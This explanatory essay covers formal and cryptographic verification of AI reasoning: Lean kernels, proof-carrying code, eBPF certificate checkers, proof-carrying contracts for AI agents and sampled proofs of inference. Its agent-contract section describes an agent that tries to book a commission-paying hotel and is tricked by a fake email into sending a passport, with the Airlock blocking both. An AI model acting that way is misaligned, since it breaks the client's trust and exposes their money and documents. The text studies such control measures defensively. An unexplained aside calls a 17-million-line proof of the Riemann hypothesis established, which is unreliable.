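# Inferences that carry proofs: how AI reasoning is verified, and how far people can audit the theories behind it

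## What it means for an inference to carry a proof

Formal verification means writing a claim in an exact symbolic language and proving it in steps small enough for a computer to check. Mathematicians use it for theorems, and engineers use it for programs, chips and network protocols. It can also be used to check AI reasoning. A language model can produce a long, fluent argument containing a wrong step that a reader may well miss. If the model also returns a formal proof of its conclusion, the reader can run a checker on the proof, regardless of what produced it.

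A proof-carrying claim is a claim that comes with a proof. An accepted proof shows that the conclusion follows from certain axioms, definitions and rules. People have to decide separately whether those are the right ones.

### Theories, statements and proofs

A theory T consists of a formal language, a list of axioms, a stock of definitions, and rules of inference that lead from sentences already proved to new ones. A formal statement φ is one sentence in that language. A proof p of φ in T is, in the textbook version, a finite list of sentences that ends in φ, where every sentence on the list is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. "p is a proof of φ in T" is then a relation between written objects, and a program can decide it:

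check(T, p, φ) = true or false

The program checks each step of p against the rules, and how plausible a step seems does not affect the result. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, Peano Lab's documentation of a small proof checker for arithmetic, states a condition for success of exactly this form. It also requires φ to be the formula with which the session began, whatever the search did on the way.

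Finding p can take far more work than checking it. Discovering by hand that 8051 is 83 × 97 takes many trial divisions, but confirming it takes one multiplication. The gap is much larger in proof search. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10^40 candidate proofs of forty steps, while a checker given the right one has only forty steps to check. A skilled mathematician or a trained model can narrow the search, but there is also a limit in principle. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof, and the same is true of any consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. So no computable formula bounds the length of the shortest proof in terms of the length of the statement. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement φ has a proof by listing every string up to that length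 and checking them all.

Even a mechanical check can take a lot of computation. Lean, the proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, accepts "2 + 3 = 5" by the rule that anything equals itself, because its checker evaluates both sides and gets the same number. A proof can use the same rule for an equation that takes an enormous calculation to evaluate.

### The sum of two even numbers

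The argument takes one line on paper. If m = 2j and n = 2k, then m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is twice a whole number. The Lean version below follows an example in Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, with different names.

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  Exists.elim hm (fun j (hj : m = 2 * j) =>
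  Exists.elim hn (fun k (hk : n = 2 * k) =>
    Exists.intro (j + k)
      (calc m + n
        _ = 2 * j + 2 * k := by rw [hj, hk]
        _ = 2 * (j + k)   := by rw [Nat.mul_add])))
```

The line that starts with `def` adds a definition to the theory: a natural number n is even when there exists (∃) a natural number k with n = 2k. The formal statement runs from `theorem` to the next `:=`. It means that for all natural numbers m and n, given a proof `hm` that m is even and a proof `hn` that n is even, m + n is even. Everything after that `:=` is the proof.

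`Exists.elim` takes a claim that a number exists and gives that number a name, so the rest of the proof can use it. `Exists.intro` proves an existence claim from a number and a proof that the number satisfies the claim. `by rw` calls a tactic, a helper program that builds part of a proof, here by replacing equals with equals. Tactics run before the check, and only their output goes to the kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects the proof.

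*Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide to writing your own checker, describes the central step. For a theorem, the kernel works out what the supplied proof proves, then compares the result with the claim. In the example, the check goes roughly like this.

1. The kernel confirms that `IsEven` turns a natural number into a proposition, as its author declared, and stores the definition under its name.
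2. It confirms that the theorem's statement is a well-formed proposition with no loose variables.
3. It enters the proof with arbitrary m and n, and records that `hm` proves `IsEven m` and `hn` proves `IsEven n`.
4. At `Exists.elim hm` the rule needs an existence claim. The kernel unfolds the definition, puts m in the place of n, and obtains ∃ k, m = 2 * k, which fits. From here on j stands for such a number and `hj` for the proof that m = 2 * j. The same happens with n, k and `hk`.
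5. At `Exists.intro (j + k)` the rule needs a proof that m + n = 2 * (j + k). The supplied chain has two links. One goes from m + n to 2 * j + 2 * k by way of `hj` and `hk`. The other goes from there to 2 * (j + k) by `Nat.mul_add`, a library theorem (a(b + c) = ab + ac) that the kernel accepted earlier and now looks up by name. The links meet in the middle, so the chain gives the equation that the rule needs.
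6. The kernel puts the assumptions back in front and has a proof that for all even m and n there is a number whose double is m + n. It unfolds `IsEven (m + n)` in the claim, finds the same expression, and adds the theorem to its store.

Only the choice of j + k required invention. If someone had supplied j * k instead, the rule in step 5 would have required a proof that m + n = 2 * (j * k). That equation is false for most numbers, so the kernel would have rejected any attempted proof.

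### Proofs as programs

In programming, a type is a label such as "natural number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and compilers check that a program's parts fit together by type. The six steps above are a check of this kind. The logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard found that propositions behave like types and proofs like programs of those types, which is now called the Curry-Howard correspondence. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof that some number has a property is a number together with a proof that this number has the property. Falsehood is a type with no members, so no program can have that type.

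Read as a program, `sum_even` takes two numbers, each with its half and a proof that the half is correct, and returns half of their sum with a proof of the same kind. Checking whether a text proves a theorem then means checking whether a program has a given type. Rocq's manual accordingly describes the proof assistant's kernel as only a type checker. Lean adds a rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal, even if one is elegant and the other ugly.

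### De Bruijn's small checker and Milner's guarded type

Proof assistants grow large because they need editors, notation, search procedures and thousands of tactics, and all of that code has bugs. Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) reports a remark by J Moore, who built the prover NQTHM with Robert Boyer. Moore said that for a long time, anyone who wanted to believe everything NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs than the program, because the program was longer.

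The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn proposed letting a system search for proofs by any method, as long as it produces a complete proof in a simple language that a small independent program can check. This is called the de Bruijn criterion. Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that someone who completely distrusts a proof can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that program and the logic itself. Lean and Rocq follow this design. According to ammkrn, writing a checker for Lean takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of a determined amateur.

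Robin Milner's 1972 proof assistant, Stanford LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), ran out of memory because it stored complete proofs on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he and his colleagues stopped keeping the proofs. They designed a programming language, ML, with a guarded type called `thm`. Only a few functions, which implement the axioms and rules of inference, can create a value of this type. Users can write whatever programs they like on top of these functions, and any `thm` a program produces must result from a chain of legitimate inferences. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) reproduces the system's 1979 preface, which states that "all values of type thm must be theorems".

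Both designs shrink the trusted base, meaning everything that has to be correct for an accepted proof to mean what it should. They differ when a proof is sent to someone else. An LCF theorem is a value inside a running program, so the recipient must rerun the sender's script or trust the sender's report that it ran. A proof term can be saved in a file and checked without running any of the sender's code, which makes it safer to receive from a stranger or an AI system. An LCF system could narrow this gap by recording its proofs, since, as Paulson (2022) points out in *Memories*, all the construction happens in one confined part of the code.

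### What the recipient still has to accept

Suppose `sum_even` arrives from a language model and the kernel accepts it. Four things are still open.

1. The checker. The kernel is a program, and so is the compiler that built it, and both run on an operating system and a chip. A soundness bug anywhere in the kernel could let a false theorem through. Independent checkers help, because a bad proof then has to slip past all of them. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For high-risk cases it recommends that the recipient write the statement in a trusted file, build the proof in a sandbox, and compare the two with a separate tool that can run a second checker alongside Lean's own. Even then, a fault common to all the checkers would go unnoticed.

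2. The axioms. A kernel checks that an axiom is a well-formed sentence and then admits it. Someone could declare 0 = 1 as an axiom, and every statement in the language would become provable. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, and for ordinary mathematics the list should contain at most three standard ones, among them a version of the axiom of choice. No check can finish this job. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so people accept the axioms on long experience and on arguments from outside the theory.

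3. The definitions in the statement. The kernel checked that `IsEven` makes sense, which is less than checking that it means "even". Mathlib, the main shared library for Lean, defines `Even a` differently: a = r + r for some r, in any type that has addition. For natural numbers the two definitions agree. For fractions they part from ordinary usage, because 3 = 3/2 + 3/2, and so "3 is even" is a theorem about the rational numbers. Mathlib has no error here. Its contributors wanted a general notion, and Damiano Testa argued for it in a public discussion in March 2022 (Brasca and Testa (2022) took part). A reader who sees only the familiar word will misread the theorem all the same. ammkrn describes how someone could exploit this on purpose, by changing a definition so deep in the library that no referee looks at it, or by swapping in a character that looks like another. Statement fidelity is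 the name for the property at stake: the formal statement, with its definitions unfolded, matches the claim in ordinary language.

4. The link from the statement to the world. `sum_even` is about numbers. If two crates each hold an even number of bottles, the theorem gives an even total, provided that somebody counted correctly and nothing broke on the way. With a chip or a network protocol the gap is wider, because engineers must first describe the system in mathematical terms, as Lean's tutorial notes, and the proof is about the description. A kernel has no access to the chip.

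A reader mostly has to decide only once whether to accept a checker and its axioms, and that decision covers every proof that uses them. The reader has to assess definitions and links to the world again for each claim, and this is harder to delegate because it requires working out what somebody meant.

### Checked, true and understood

A claim is checked when a kernel has accepted a proof of its formal statement. It is true when things are as it describes. A person understands it when they can see why it holds. People easily mistake one of these for another, partly because all three hold in a case like `sum_even`.

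A kernel can accept a proof of a false statement, and a statement can be true without a proof that a kernel has checked. If 0 = 1 is among the axioms, a kernel will accept a proof of anything. If the theory is sound but the description of a chip is wrong, a theorem can be true of the description and false of the chip. Most published mathematics has never been checked by a kernel, and nobody takes that as a reason to think it false. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers.

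Anyone can see why the sum of two even numbers is even by drawing each number as two equal rows of dots and laying the drawings end to end, which keeps the two rows equal. This picture convinces people who have never heard of a kernel, but a kernel cannot use it. An automated search could also return a proof term millions of symbols long for a hard theorem, and the kernel would accept it even if no person had read a line of it. Such a proof is not surveyable, meaning that nobody can read it through and grasp it as a whole. A correct proof may also be uninteresting. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that a journal judges both whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35 as readily as anything else.

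### A note on names

"Proof-carrying knowledge" is used loosely here for conclusions that people can accept from an untrusted source because a formal proof comes with them. The term is not established, but several related ones are. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code, in which programs arrive with safety proofs. *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) proposed a scheme for access rights. In *Proof-Carrying Data*, every message in a distributed system comes with cryptographic evidence that its contents and history obey given rules. Cryptographers also use "proof of knowledge" for a protocol by which one party convinces another that it possesses, say, a secret key. The word "knowledge" in "proof-carrying knowledge" somewhat overstates what the recipient gets, which is a checked claim. How much the recipient then knows depends on how well those four points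 hold up.

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from a theory, no matter who or what produced it. A cryptographic proof can show that a given model produced an output, but the output may still be false.

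## Proof-carrying code, from packet filters to AI agents

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University wanted an operating system to run machine code from strangers. Their test case was the packet filter, a short routine that looks at each message arriving over the network and decides whether a particular application wants it. The university's network carried about a thousand packets a second, so a filter has to be fast, and it runs fastest inside the core of the operating system. Code in that position can also overwrite anything in memory. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the author of the filter supply a proof that it would not. (The "kernel" in their title is the core of the operating system and has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.)

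### A policy in three parts

The designers of the operating system publish a safety policy, which has four rules for packet filters. A filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and it may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forward in its own code, so it has to finish. It must not change certain registers (storage slots in the processor) that the operating system relies on.

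Necula and Lee put such rules into a form that a program can apply:

1. A verification-condition generator reads a machine-code program and computes a logical formula from it. If the formula is true, no instruction in the program breaks the rules.
2. A list of axioms and inference rules determines what counts as a proof of the formula. It covers ordinary logic and arithmetic on 64-bit numbers.
3. A precondition describes the state in which the operating system promises to call the code. For the filters it includes a packet length of at least 64 bytes and a scratch area that does not overlap the packet.

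Together these make up the theory, and the producer and the recipient of the code each have a copy.

### From machine code to a formula

A simpler policy from the same paper shows the mechanism. The operating system keeps a table whose entries have two words, a tag and, 8 bytes further on, some data. It calls a user's program with the address of that user's entry in register r0. The program may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Write rd(a) for "address a is safe to read", wr(a) for "address a is safe to write", ∧ for "and", and ⇒ for "implies". The main part of the precondition is then

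rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (mem[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

Here is a program for this policy, shorter than the one in the paper:

```
1   load   r2 <- mem[r0]
2   if r2 = 0, go to 4
3   store  mem[r0 + 8] <- r2
4   return
```

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. At each instruction, it records what must be true for the rest of the run to be safe.

- At 4 the condition is "true", because this policy asks nothing of the final state.
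- At 3 it is wr(r0 + 8).
- At 2 it is r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8), since the jump skips the store.
- At 1 it is rd(r0) ∧ (mem[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8)). The load must be from a readable address, and mem[r0] takes the place of r2.

The formal statement is that for every value of r0 and every state of memory, the precondition implies the condition at instruction 1. The proof is short because the precondition already contains both halves of that condition. If a programmer deleted instruction 2, the condition would become rd(r0) ∧ wr(r0 + 8). The precondition does not imply this, because the tag might be zero, so nobody can prove the implication as long as the rules are sound.

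Necula and Lee deliberately made their program reach the tag in a roundabout way, adding 8 to the address and then subtracting 8, as optimized code often does. The proof therefore needs the law a + b − b = a. Because the processor computes modulo 2^64, this law holds only if a is between 0 and 2^64 − 1, so their axiom includes that condition. Without it, someone could set a = 2^64 and b = 0, derive 0 = 2^64, and then prove any program safe.

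Necula and Lee proved a theorem on paper that connects the formula to the running program. They described an abstract version of the processor, a DEC Alpha, that stops at any forbidden read or write. If the formula has a proof, the program never attempts one on this abstract machine. The real Alpha has no such checks, but a program that never triggers them behaves the same way on both machines. The abstract machine leaves out the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts, which they considered irrelevant to the task.

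### Checking, size and speed

The producer's theorem prover, which Necula and Lee call "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds to prove a filter safe unless it got stuck, in which case the programmer had to add another fact about arithmetic to it. The producer then packed the code and the proof into one file.

The operating system extracts the code from the file it receives, runs the generator on it again, and checks that the proof proves the resulting formula. Because the system computes the formula itself, the producer cannot substitute a proof of an easier one. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula will probably change and the proof will fail the check, but any altered code that passes also obeys the policy. The proofs are terms in a typed language called LF, so the system checks a proof by type-checking it, and the checker was about five pages of C.

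Necula and Lee wrote four filters in assembly language and measured them on a 175-MHz machine. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are standard network protocols.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
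| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. After the check, the filters ran at full speed, with no further tests. They were about ten times faster than filters run by the usual method at the time, the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets a filter step by step and tests each memory access. They were also about 25 per cent faster than filters that used software fault isolation, which inserts tests into the machine code. The operating system checks each proof only once. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, or a little over a second at a thousand packets a second. Compared with fault isolation, it took 28,000 packets, or about half a minute at the same rate.

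A digital signature would probably have been quicker to check, but it shows only where code came from, and a trusted company can still sign an unsafe program.

The proof does not show that the filter accepts the right packets. The policy places no condition on the result, so a filter that rejected every packet would pass. The automatic prover also could not handle loops, so for a 39-instruction checksum routine, Necula and Lee had to write by hand a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Checking that proof took 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version.

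### An unsound typing rule, and Appel's smaller theory

Necula and Lee wrote that after a successful check the operating system is "absolutely certain" that the code respects the policy. That certainty depends on the generator and the axioms, and both grew. SpecialJ, a later system, compiled Java programs to machine code with attached proofs that used typing rules as axioms. Under a typical rule, if x points to a pair in memory, then the contents of address x have the type of the pair's first member and those of x + 1 have the type of its second.

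In *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, Wu, Appel and Stump (2003) counted the lines a recipient of such code had to trust. The generator had 23,000 lines of C, the proof checker had 1,400, a small interpreter that helped it search had 800, and the typing rules had 700, for a total of about 26,000. They also report that League and colleagues had shown one of SpecialJ's typing rules to be unsound. A proof checker cannot catch this kind of error because it takes the rules as given. The fault was in the smallest of the four parts, so the number of lines was a poor guide to where the error would be.

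Andrew Appel of Princeton University had already proposed a remedy in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001). He objected that people had proved the older systems' typing rules sound only on paper, and often for a simplified version of the rules. A bug in the generator would also make everyone prove and check the wrong formula, and a machine-checked proof of the whole generator would have been daunting. So he removed the generator and stopped treating typing rules as axioms.

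What remains is general-purpose logic, a few axioms of arithmetic, and a definition of the processor. A machine state is a pair (r, m), where r gives the contents of the registers and m the contents of memory. Each instruction is a relation between the state before and the state after. For "load register i from the address in register j plus c", with primes marking the state afterwards, the definition is

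r′(i) = m(r(j) + c) ∧ readable(r(j) + c) ∧ (for every x ≠ i, r′(x) = r(x)) ∧ m′ = m

Register i gets the contents of the address, and everything else stays the same. The "readable" clause is the safety policy. Under it, a load from a forbidden address has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state, wherever in memory the program is placed. If the designers forget to describe an instruction, programs that use it count as unsafe, which inconveniences compiler writers but doesn't endanger the recipient.

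Typing rules are still used, but as lemmas that the producer has to prove. Appel defines a type as a set of values, where a value is a memory together with an address, so the rule about pairs becomes a statement about sets. An unsound rule could not be proved. The producer can also invent a type system for a new language and send it with its proofs, and the recipient's theory stays the same.

Wu and colleagues put the trusted part of this version at 2,668 lines, about a tenth of the older figure. More than half of it, 1,465 lines, describes how the Sparc processor encodes and executes its instructions. No proof can remove that part, because it connects the theory to a particular chip, and somebody has to compare it with the manual.

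The drawback was that a foundational proof could be 1,000 times as large as the program. Proofs in Necula's compact format had been about four times the program's size, and he later reduced them to an eighth of its size, not counting the Java type information that had to be sent with the code. Wu and colleagues eliminated much of the extra size by sending the rules first. The producer supplies a type checker written as a small logic program, with a proof for each of its rules. The recipient checks those proofs once, then runs the type checker on each new program. This added only 366 lines to the trusted code.

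### Keel and the Linux certificate checker

Linux now routinely runs small programs from users, called eBPF programs, inside its kernel. Their format grew out of the Berkeley Packet Filter, against which Necula and Lee had measured the speed of their own filters. By default, eBPF programs don't come with proofs. Instead, a built-in analyser, the eBPF verifier, follows every path through a program and tracks the range in which each value can lie. The verifier is fast, but it rejects some safe programs.

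In an example from *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), a program writes u bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer, where u is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − u bytes right after them. The second write ends at byte u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest, so it fits. The verifier, however, tracks u and 800 − u separately. Each is at most 800, so it adds the two limits, gets 1,600, and rejects the program.

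Two recent projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, use proofs to fill this gap. When the verifier cannot establish a safety condition C on a path with path condition P, it writes down the formula P ∧ ¬C, meaning that the program takes this path and the condition fails. In the example, leaving aside some conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, this is

0 ≤ u ≤ 800 ∧ u + (800 − u) > 800

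An untrusted solver outside the core of Linux looks for a proof that no value of u makes the formula true. If it finds one, it returns a certificate, which Linux checks. The certificate for this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty steps only remove the conversions. Others cancel u against −u to get 800, and the last ones derive a contradiction from 800 > 800. According to Cai and colleagues, these certificates have let Linux accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

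The weak point was the checker, the one component that people were asked to trust because it was small and simple. BCF's checker is about 5,000 lines of C, compared with five pages in 1996, partly because it has 50 kinds of proof step, some of which do substantial algebra at once to keep certificates short. While formalizing it, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. Some rules used algebra that fails for fixed-width numbers. Some kinds of step read their premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the sender had written. Missing tests let the checker access memory out of bounds. The researchers forged certificates that "refuted" formulas that do have solutions, which would let an unsafe program pass a safety check.

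Keel, their replacement, reads the same certificates and connects to Linux at the same points. It also comes with machine-checked proofs about itself, all done in Lean.

They first wrote the checker as a short mathematical program and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. They then wrote a second version in a small fragment of C, which can run inside Linux, and proved that it does the same as the mathematical one. They also proved that the C version never accesses memory outside its own blocks and that it frees every block, even if Linux refuses a request for more memory at any point. Finally, they proved that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input, so nobody can stall the machine with a huge certificate. The checker enforces these limits with two counters, which it sets at the start according to the input's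 size and reduces before every loop step and every request for memory.

The algebraic rules are in a table separate from the checker's logic. Anyone adding a rule has to prove only that rule's identity, without changing anything else. This approach applies Appel's treatment of typing rules to bit arithmetic.

In the researchers' own tests, Keel loaded exactly the same program files as BCF's checker. On 1,891 certificates, it accepted everything that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker had rejected. It also rejected the forgeries. The proofs did not slow it down, since it was 1.3 times faster than BCF's checker overall and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4 per cent of certificates.

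Cai and colleagues list what a user of Keel still has to trust: their definitions of bit arithmetic and of the C fragment, their description of how Linux hands out memory, the program that prints the finished C code, the C compiler, and the eBPF verifier. The verifier is on the list because it writes the formula, and the 23,000-line generator in SpecialJ had to be trusted for the same reason. If the verifier writes the wrong P or the wrong C, Keel will check a proof of the wrong formula. Lean's checker also belongs on the list because it accepted the proofs about Keel, but the researchers leave it off.

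### Contracts for AI agents

A packet filter is finished before anyone checks it, but an AI agent that books travel or pays invoices decides what to do as it goes, so nobody can prove its whole plan safe in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes asking for a proof with every action.

Two parties first agree on a contract in formal language, with clauses that must hold at every moment and a goal that ends the job. The agent runs inside a closed environment, the Airlock, which holds whatever needs protecting, such as money or a passport. The agent can reach the outside world only through a fixed set of tools that the Airlock provides. With each tool call, it submits a Lean proof that the clauses will hold throughout the call, whatever the outside world returns. The Airlock itself works out the statement to be proved, using the contract, a model of what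 each tool can do, and what the agent can see. If the proof checks, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the call is not made, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

Their running example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights of hotels and a visa. The clauses require that total commitments not exceed 2,000 euros, that the passport go only to the consulate, and that every hotel booked have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds 300 euros for the agency until the job is done.

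In the illustrative session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to prove is false and the call fails. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the first answer stays on record. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books a night for 900 euros. Later, an email that claims to come from the visa office asks for the passport at an unfamiliar address. The agent is deceived and tries to send it, but the call fails because the address is not on the approved list. The Airlock can block these calls without recognizing a bribe or a fraud, because the clause would be false after each call.

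This means the clauses hold whether or not the agent is honest. Ciliberto and colleagues prove this for any agent, with Lean proofs accompanying the paper. An ordinary permission system has to decide in advance which calls to allow. Here the agent can spread the budget over hotels however it likes, as long as it can show each time that the total stays within the limit.

The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the models of the tools. If the booking tool's model sets a maximum price and the hotel charges an extra fee on top of that maximum, the proof will be valid but the family will be over budget. An AI model rates the hotel using a prompt that both sides fixed at the start. The contract treats that rating as true by definition, so a bad hotel with a good rating satisfies the clause.

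The contract itself may also be wrong, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that writing a good one takes substantial work. In their own example, the formulas for the clauses and the goal cover hotels, nights, amounts, ratings and the visa, but omit the city. Unless the booking tool restricts the choice, the agency would earn its 300 euros even if it booked three well-rated hotels in the wrong country. They suggest tested templates and reusable modules for common tasks such as payments, which would at least let many users share the work of finding such gaps.

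### Answers that come with proofs

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea to a model's answers and call it proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a program can evaluate. The inputs x are signed documents and multiple-choice selections, and an answer y complies exactly when φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system returns y with a proof that it complies, and the user runs an independent checker before acting on the answer. Avni and colleagues built working examples for a tax calculation, an autonomous car's compliance with rules, and the transparency of recommendations.

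Since a program can evaluate φ, a user with the same documents could often skip the proof and calculate φ(x, y) directly. The proof saves effort when the calculation is long. It also gives an auditor something definite to examine, which Avni and colleagues consider their main contribution. Before acting, the user enters a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment fixes the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time without revealing them. The user discloses them only if an auditor asks. Nobody can later claim to have relied on a different answer or an earlier rule.

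Free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the published rule are all out of scope. If someone signs a false invoice, the tax calculation can comply with the rule and still give the wrong tax.

A user may also want to show compliance without revealing the documents. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) describes a way to turn a formal rule into an equation that cryptographic tools can handle. Zero stands for true and any positive number for false. The equation s = t becomes (s − t)², which is zero only when s and t are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number is zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is zero.

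Take the rule that the payment equals the invoice and that the approver is employee 1 or employee 2. It turns into

(payment − invoice)² + (approver − 1)² × (approver − 2)² = 0

With a payment of 90, an invoice of 90 and approver 2, the left side is 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the action complies. With a payment of 95, the left side is 25, so the action does not comply. A cryptographic proof can then convince someone that the sender has values that solve the equation, and can keep those values secret. Gabbay adds that such a certificate does not show that the rule is the right one.

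### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference can also show which model produced an output. A customer who pays for a large model over the internet can't directly tell whether the provider ran a smaller, cheaper one instead. To make the proof possible, the provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The proof then shows that some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the network turn input x into output y.

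If the model wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the proof is still valid. Such a proof can still show, for example, that the model in use is the one a regulator certified, or that a company does not show auditors a fairer model than the one its customers get.

The standard tool is the SNARK, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check, even when the calculation is enormous. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the calculation itself, because every elementary step requires demanding cryptographic operations. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with up to 13 billion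 parameters. That is far too slow for a chat service that has to answer in seconds, although it might be acceptable for a rare and important decision.

Anchuri and colleagues get the time down to milliseconds by checking only a sample. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit computes its value from the values in the layer before:

a_j = σ(Σ_i w_ij a_i)

The sum runs over the units i that feed into unit j, the w_ij are the weights, and σ is a fixed function. The provider commits to every value from the run with a Merkle tree, which fixes a long list with a single short fingerprint and lets the provider reveal individual entries later. The customer picks an output unit at random, asks for its value and the values of the units that feed into it, and checks that they satisfy the equation. The customer then picks one of those feeding units at random and repeats the check,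 moving down one layer each time until reaching the input, which the customer already knows.

Following a path matters because, in the researchers' experiments, two different models diverged mainly in the late layers. If they had tested single units at random, as they first considered, a test in an early layer would usually have passed even though the models differed.

This method gives the customer a weaker guarantee than a SNARK, which covers every step, because sampling can miss a discrepancy. Anchuri and colleagues present it mainly as a defence against a provider who runs a substantially different model. In their experiments with image classifiers and the language model Llama-2-7B, the test detected the substitution every time when the two models behaved very differently. A provider might also try to construct a false list of values that passes the test. The researchers tried several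 ways of doing this and none worked, but it is only a conjecture that this is hard in general. The revealed values also give away information about the model, which a provider may not accept.

Anchuri and colleagues think the method is best suited to auditing, where the chance of catching a cheating provider grows with the number of queries. If a single test catches the provider with probability 0.3, twenty independent tests all miss with probability 0.7^20, which is less than one in a thousand. They also describe a version for two competing providers, at least one of which is honest. When the two disagree about an answer, the customer can find out which is right in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the model's size.

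## Computer proofs too long to read: the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

A packet filter's proof is a few hundred bytes long, so a patient person could check one by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem with a computation of about a billion cases, which nobody could check by hand. Appel and Haken reported that the proof's length and its reliance on computers dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the work. The question of whether to believe a proof nobody has read is therefore decades older than the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

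### From every map to a finite list

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border get different colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which was accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Mathematicians later produced a correct proof by repairing Kempe's.

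It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner, because a small extra region can cover any corner where more of them meet. Suppose that some map of this kind needs five colours, and take the one with the fewest regions. Write N for the number of corners, E for borders and F for regions, counting the outside as a region. Euler's formula gives N − E + F = 2. Every border has two ends and every corner joins three of them, so 3N = 2E. Together these give the average number of sides per region:

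2E/F = 6 − 12/F

The average is below six, so some region has at most five sides. If it is a triangle, erasing one side merges it with a neighbour. The new map has fewer regions, so four colours are enough for it. When the side is restored, the triangle's three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for the triangle. The original map therefore does not need five colours, contrary to the assumption. A similar trick works for a region with four sides.

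A pentagon's five neighbours may use all four colours. Kempe tried to free a colour for the pentagon by swapping two colours, say red and green, throughout a connected group of red and green regions. He sometimes needed two swaps, and he overlooked that the first can break up the group the second depends on.

Later mathematicians gave up on single pentagons and looked at larger groups of regions, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if an argument like the one for the triangle shows that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that could be a smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

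Showing that a configuration is reducible means going through the possible colourings of the ring of regions around it and looking for colour swaps that let the colouring extend inwards. A ring of 14 regions gives about 20 million cases. Showing that a set is unavoidable starts with giving each region a score equal to its number of sides. Fixed rules then move fractions of these scores between neighbouring regions. The average score stays below six, so at least one region ends up with a score below six. The last step is to list every possible neighbourhood of such a region and find a configuration from the set in each.

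Appel and Haken checked some 10,000 cases of unavoidability by hand and used a computer to check reducibility. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler proof with 633 configurations, but it still depended on code that nobody could verify by reading. Running the code again would catch a hardware fault but would repeat any programming mistake.

### Gonthier's formal proof

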